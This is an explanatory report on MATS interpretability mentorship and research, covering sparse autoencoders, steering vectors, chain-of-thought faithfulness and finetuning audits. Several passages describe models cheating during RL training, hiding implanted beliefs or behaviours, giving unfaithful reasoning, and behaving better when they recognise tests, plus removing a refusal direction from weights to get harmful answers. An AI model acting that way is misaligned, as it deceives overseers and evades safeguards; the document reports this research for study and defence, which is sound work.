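MATS itself is strict because it regards mentors' time as its tightest constraint. It would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", and in Summer 2023 one mentor accepted nobody. Limited mentor time is a good reason for a high bar, but not for leaving hundreds of hours of applicants' work unpaid. A shorter first task followed by a longer paid one would reduce that unpaid work at MATS's expense, though Nanda would then have less evidence for choosing the 32.

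Participants' reports are mostly favourable. Nanda says the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Jay Bailey, who took part in Winter 2022-23 but did not get a place in the research phase, called the training a great way to test his fit for the field and said it helped him firm up his plans. Itamar Pres, a trainee in Summer 2023, said it made him both more confident and more sceptical.

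The testimonials cannot show how common the experiences they describe are, because MATS chose which ones to publish and people who found the phase miserable are less likely to write one. The 14 people who audited the Winter 2023-24 training are better evidence, because they knew they could not continue and so must have expected the teaching to be worth their time. As far as MATS knows, though, none of them completed the sprint, which was the most demanding part, so their choice to audit is only weak evidence of its value.

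### From scholar to mentor or founder

Several interpretability mentors started as MATS scholars. According to MATS, Hoogland was in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, rather than an interpretability stream, a year before he became a mentor.

Conmy worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and took part in MATS before joining Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. He was a mentor by Winter 2024-25, later led DeepMind's applied interpretability team, and has since moved to Anthropic.

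Panickssery was a software engineer at the payments company Stripe before she joined MATS in Summer 2023. She then went to Anthropic, and she too was a mentor by Winter 2024-25. (MATS lists one of her papers under Winter 2022-23, but her biography gives the summer.)

Marius Hobbhahn, a scholar in Winter 2022-23, co-founded Apollo Research with Sharkey, a mentor in the same cohort. Nanda reported in 2025 that seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and that two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute.

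It is hard to say how much of this MATS caused, because it selects people who already look promising, and some of them would have done well anyway. Nanda cites Conmy as a scholar who arrived with several excellent interpretability papers. Wes Gurnee, whom Nanda supervised in Winter 2022-23, finished a PhD at MIT before he joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee* page. MATS may have sped up or improved careers like theirs without changing their direction.

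Panickssery's case looks more like a change of direction, since she came from an ordinary software job. But she already wanted to work on AI safety when she applied to MATS, as applicants do, and might have entered the field another way. When MATS asked the Winter 2023-24 scholars what they would have done without the program, 37% answered independent alignment research, with or without a mentor, and another 21% answered work at a technology company outside alignment.

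Hobbhahn makes the strongest causal claim, that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is in a good position to know, and a fellowship could plausibly make a difference by introducing future co-founders. However, MATS used the remark to advertise for applicants, and was unlikely to quote a founder who thought the program made no difference.

MATS reports that 75% of all its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure includes any who would have done so without the program. A fairer test of the program's effect would compare Nanda's scholars with the people who narrowly missed a place after the sprint, because the two groups were similar at that point. This comparison would probably still understate that effect, since those who missed out also got five weeks of training and, in some cases, another mentor or help with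 a paper.

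## What the streams researched and published

At first, interpretability scholars at MATS mostly studied what a model's activations represent. Neel Nanda's stream has since moved towards using whatever method helps with a safety problem, including methods that don't examine the model's internals. Lee Sharkey's stream has moved towards a fuller account of how a network's weights work.

### Sparse autoencoders

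A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations *x* from a language model and rewrites it as a sum of features from a learned dictionary:

*x̂* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f* is a fixed direction in activation space, and each *c* is how strongly that feature is present in the current input. The dictionary usually has more features than *x* has numbers, so many different sums would fit. Training chooses between them by minimising

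‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes any use of features, which pushes the SAE to explain each input with only a few. The hope is that these few match what the model represents, such as "this is a blood pressure".

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are present, a problem known as shrinkage. If a single feature is present with strength *a*, the SAE's estimate *c* minimises (*a* − *c*)² + *αc*, which gives *c* = *a* − *α*/2.

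In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two small language models. Hoagy Cunningham was the MATS scholar, and Sharkey was a co-author. To score a feature, the team had GPT-4 describe the passages that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19.

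On average, SAE features scored higher than single activations or directions from older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost gone by the last one. A more serious limit was that replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which is roughly the change from choosing among 25 equally likely words to choosing among 40.

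Cunningham and colleagues hoped their work would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could be used to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. An SAE that loses this much information can't support such a guarantee, because a dangerous feature might be in the information it lost.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell how good an SAE is. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using models trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello games. Such models represent the board internally, and researchers know its exact state. Three of the paper's authors, Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright and Can Rager, were MATS scholars.

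They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and used two measures. Coverage is how well the best single feature matches each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Reconstruction is how well all the reliable features together recover the whole board. Both run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the best results:

| | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
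| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because SAEs often split one fact across several features. One feature might detect a knight on f3 in some positions, while another detects it in the rest.

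The linear probes did better than the SAEs on everything Karvonen and colleagues tested, though they had an advantage because the researchers trained them on labelled boards and gave the SAEs no labels. The result still suggests that someone who already knows what to look for should use a probe. The test covers only two games, and only facts that the researchers thought to include. Karvonen and colleagues also reduced shrinkage by gradually changing the shape of the penalty during training.

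Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later reached a similar view of SAEs. In its December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team looked back on a year spent largely on SAEs. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results were also poor for unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. The team decided that these results didn't justify the field's level of investment in SAEs and made them a lower priority.

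### Parameter decomposition

Even a perfect SAE would show only what a model represents at one point, and not how the weights computed it. Sharkey's response, developed with Lucius Bushnaq and others, is to decompose the weights instead. Parameter decomposition writes them as a sum of components,

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + …,

and trains the components so that each is simple and only a few matter for any one input. In the medical-form model from the first section, one component might detect the slash in "120/80". The model would need it to read a blood pressure, but a researcher could remove it without changing how the model reads a patient's name.

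The components have to add up to the original weights, so the method, unlike an SAE, should leave nothing out. Getting it to work on real models is difficult. Sharkey and his co-authors tested their 2025 versions on toy networks, and acknowledged that the first version took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A full set of components could also be too large for anyone to understand, even if each one was simple.

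### Activation steering

Steering requires much less understanding. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded its activations *h*₊ and *h*₋ at one layer. They then added the difference to the activations *h* for a new prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋).

The number *c* sets the strength of the effect. The method needs no training and does not change the model's weights. Alex Turner led the work, and MATS lists Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini as the scholars.

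With a vector for weddings, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The vector had little effect on the model's performance on a test of general knowledge.

Changing a text's sentiment was harder. In a later revision of the paper, Turner and colleagues asked a larger model, OPT, to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. Steering raised the success rate from 17.5% to 43.2%, but it also raised a measure of the text's unnaturalness from about 9 to 24. Users also have to choose the layer and strength, and some vectors failed.

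MATS has not always classed this work as interpretability, which is reasonable because the main aim is to control a model. However, if adding a direction reliably changes what a model writes about, that is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

Nina Panickssery and colleagues later made steering vectors from many pairs of prompts instead of just one pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines why steering can still fail unpredictably.

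Many models represent refusal as a single direction, so anyone with the weights can remove that direction and get the model to answer harmful requests. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), the MATS scholar Aashiq Muhamed and two colleagues edited the weights to plant a false refusal direction for attackers to find. According to MATS, the standard attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded up to 65% of the time on one Llama model, so the decoy does not make it safe to release a dangerous model's weights.

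Turner's stream has since turned to controlling where a model learns a behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), by the scholars Jake Ward, Shawn Hu and Aria Wong with Turner and others, studies models that learn to cheat during training. When a monitor flagged an example as cheating, the researchers let that example update only a set of extra parameters, which they deleted afterwards. Because they had chosen in advance where to put the unwanted behaviour, they did not have to search for it. MATS reports that this method reduced or stopped the cheating while keeping the improvement on the intended tasks, even though the monitor made mistakes.

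### How structure forms during training

The learning coefficient *λ*, the central quantity in the Timaeus agenda, describes how much room there is around a solution. If we accept any weights whose loss is within *ε* of the best value, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks roughly like *ε*^*λ* as *ε* gets smaller.

If a model has two weights and its loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², both weights have to be right. The region where the loss is at most *ε* is a circle with area π*ε*, so *λ* = 1. If the loss is just *w*₁², the second weight doesn't matter, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √*ε*, so *λ* = ½. Making *ε* 100 times smaller shrinks the circle's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. The second solution is simpler in this sense, although both models have two weights. Researchers can estimate *λ* at several points in training and look for sudden changes.

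Neither of the Timaeus mentors, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, is an author of any paper that MATS features or lists as recent on its research page. The closest to their work is *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), by the scholar Pierre Beckmann and two colleagues, which takes a mechanistic approach to a partly developmental question. They studied TaxiGPT, a model trained on random walks through Manhattan. Others had taken its navigation errors as evidence that it has no coherent map.

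Beckmann and colleagues found that the model represents streets and intersections and tracks its position. It made errors when superposition caused features for different intersections to interfere with each other, and it lost track of where it was. They also found that the abilities involved appear at different stages of training.

### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reading it is far easier than finding a circuit, but a chain of thought helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

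In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning is faithful, with MATS support. Arthur Conmy supervised the project, and Nanda advised. The team wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and collected ten answers to each question. They called a pair unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than the other, and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question.

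When Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, it answered "no" on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it usually answered "no" again. The lean towards "no" never appeared in its reasoning, which in one case was that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents.

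| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates come from the revised version of the paper. Earlier versions had rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more ambiguous questions.

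Rewording a question may also make a model recall different facts, but this can't be the whole explanation, because in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument. Simple probes could also partly detect the lean in the model's activations before the reasoning began. Still, the main test measures only behaviour, and the researchers did not identify the mechanism.

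They concluded that a chain of thought is better for spotting bad reasoning than for certifying good reasoning.

Iván Arcuschin continued this work with Adrià Garriga-Alonso and others. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), they built an automated search for biases that affect a model's decisions but never appear in its reasoning. MATS lists Arcuschin as the scholar on the paper and reports that the search found previously unknown biases in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, including one involving fluency in Spanish.

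### Comparing models before and after finetuning

Developers often finetune a model, or train it further on a narrower set of data, and may not know everything that this changes. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, whom MATS supports, worked with Nanda on a method that compares a model's average activations before and after finetuning. They then contributed to a simpler method that uses only the model's outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) *v*:

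Δ(*v*) = score after finetuning − score before.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. With the suggested settings, a researcher runs the original and finetuned models on 1,000 ordinary texts and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after finetuning at each of the first 30 positions. The tokens that appear most often give clues about the finetuning, even if the texts are unrelated to it. A model finetuned on documents about baking might give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, though still too low for it to write the word.

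In tests with hidden finetuning topics, the method found more relevant tokens than the earlier method based on activations. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. "Chocolate" was among the top tokens, and the method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

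That figure probably overstates what an auditor would learn. The token "Kotlin", a programming language, points to a topic but not to the belief, which was about one feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could also check the tokens against a list of the beliefs, which a real auditor would not have. The method needs no access to activations, but it does need the original model and the full scores from both models.

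Other results from 2026 also favour simple methods. *AuditBench*, whose authors include Conmy and the MATS scholars Elias Kempf and Simon Schrodi, is a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours that they don't admit to. MATS reports that an AI agent investigating these models did best with tools that don't look inside them, though tools that do could help. *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools didn't improve explanations of the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model.

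### Pragmatic or ambitious?

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues that researchers should choose a safety problem, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of prompts, much as Turner and colleagues did in 2023, and SAEs did no better.

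The team argues that progress on complete reverse engineering has been disappointing, though it does not claim that the goal is impossible. It argues that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. Nanda's stream for Winter 2027 follows this approach. One example MATS gives of the stream's work is stopping models from realising that they are being tested.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of AI. He names parameter decomposition and singular learning theory (the basis of the Timaeus agenda) among the promising directions.

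Gao says the ambitious approach can measure its progress too. A well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it did this by training new models designed to be easier to interpret. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. He sees this as room for improvement, but it also suggests that the goal is far away.

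One reader objected that a person could never keep all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that a less complete version of Gao's goal would just be pragmatic interpretability. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that scientists often can't predict how their most important discoveries will be used, so asking for a payoff within ten years would steer them away from the research that leads to those discoveries. Another replied that most progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, which may not produce understanding.

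The evidence favours the pragmatic approach for finding problems. A steering vector exposed behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and comparing output scores gave clues to beliefs that a model had learned to hide. But a developer may also need to know that a model has no hidden goal, and a method that finds clues to a third of the hidden beliefs cannot establish that. This is the best reason to keep some people working on the ambitious approach. TaxiGPT is a small example of what that approach can add, since the model's errors alone had suggested the wrong conclusion about its map. No one has yet explained a frontier model well enough to rule out a hidden goal, so the ambitious approach remains an uncertain, long-term effort.
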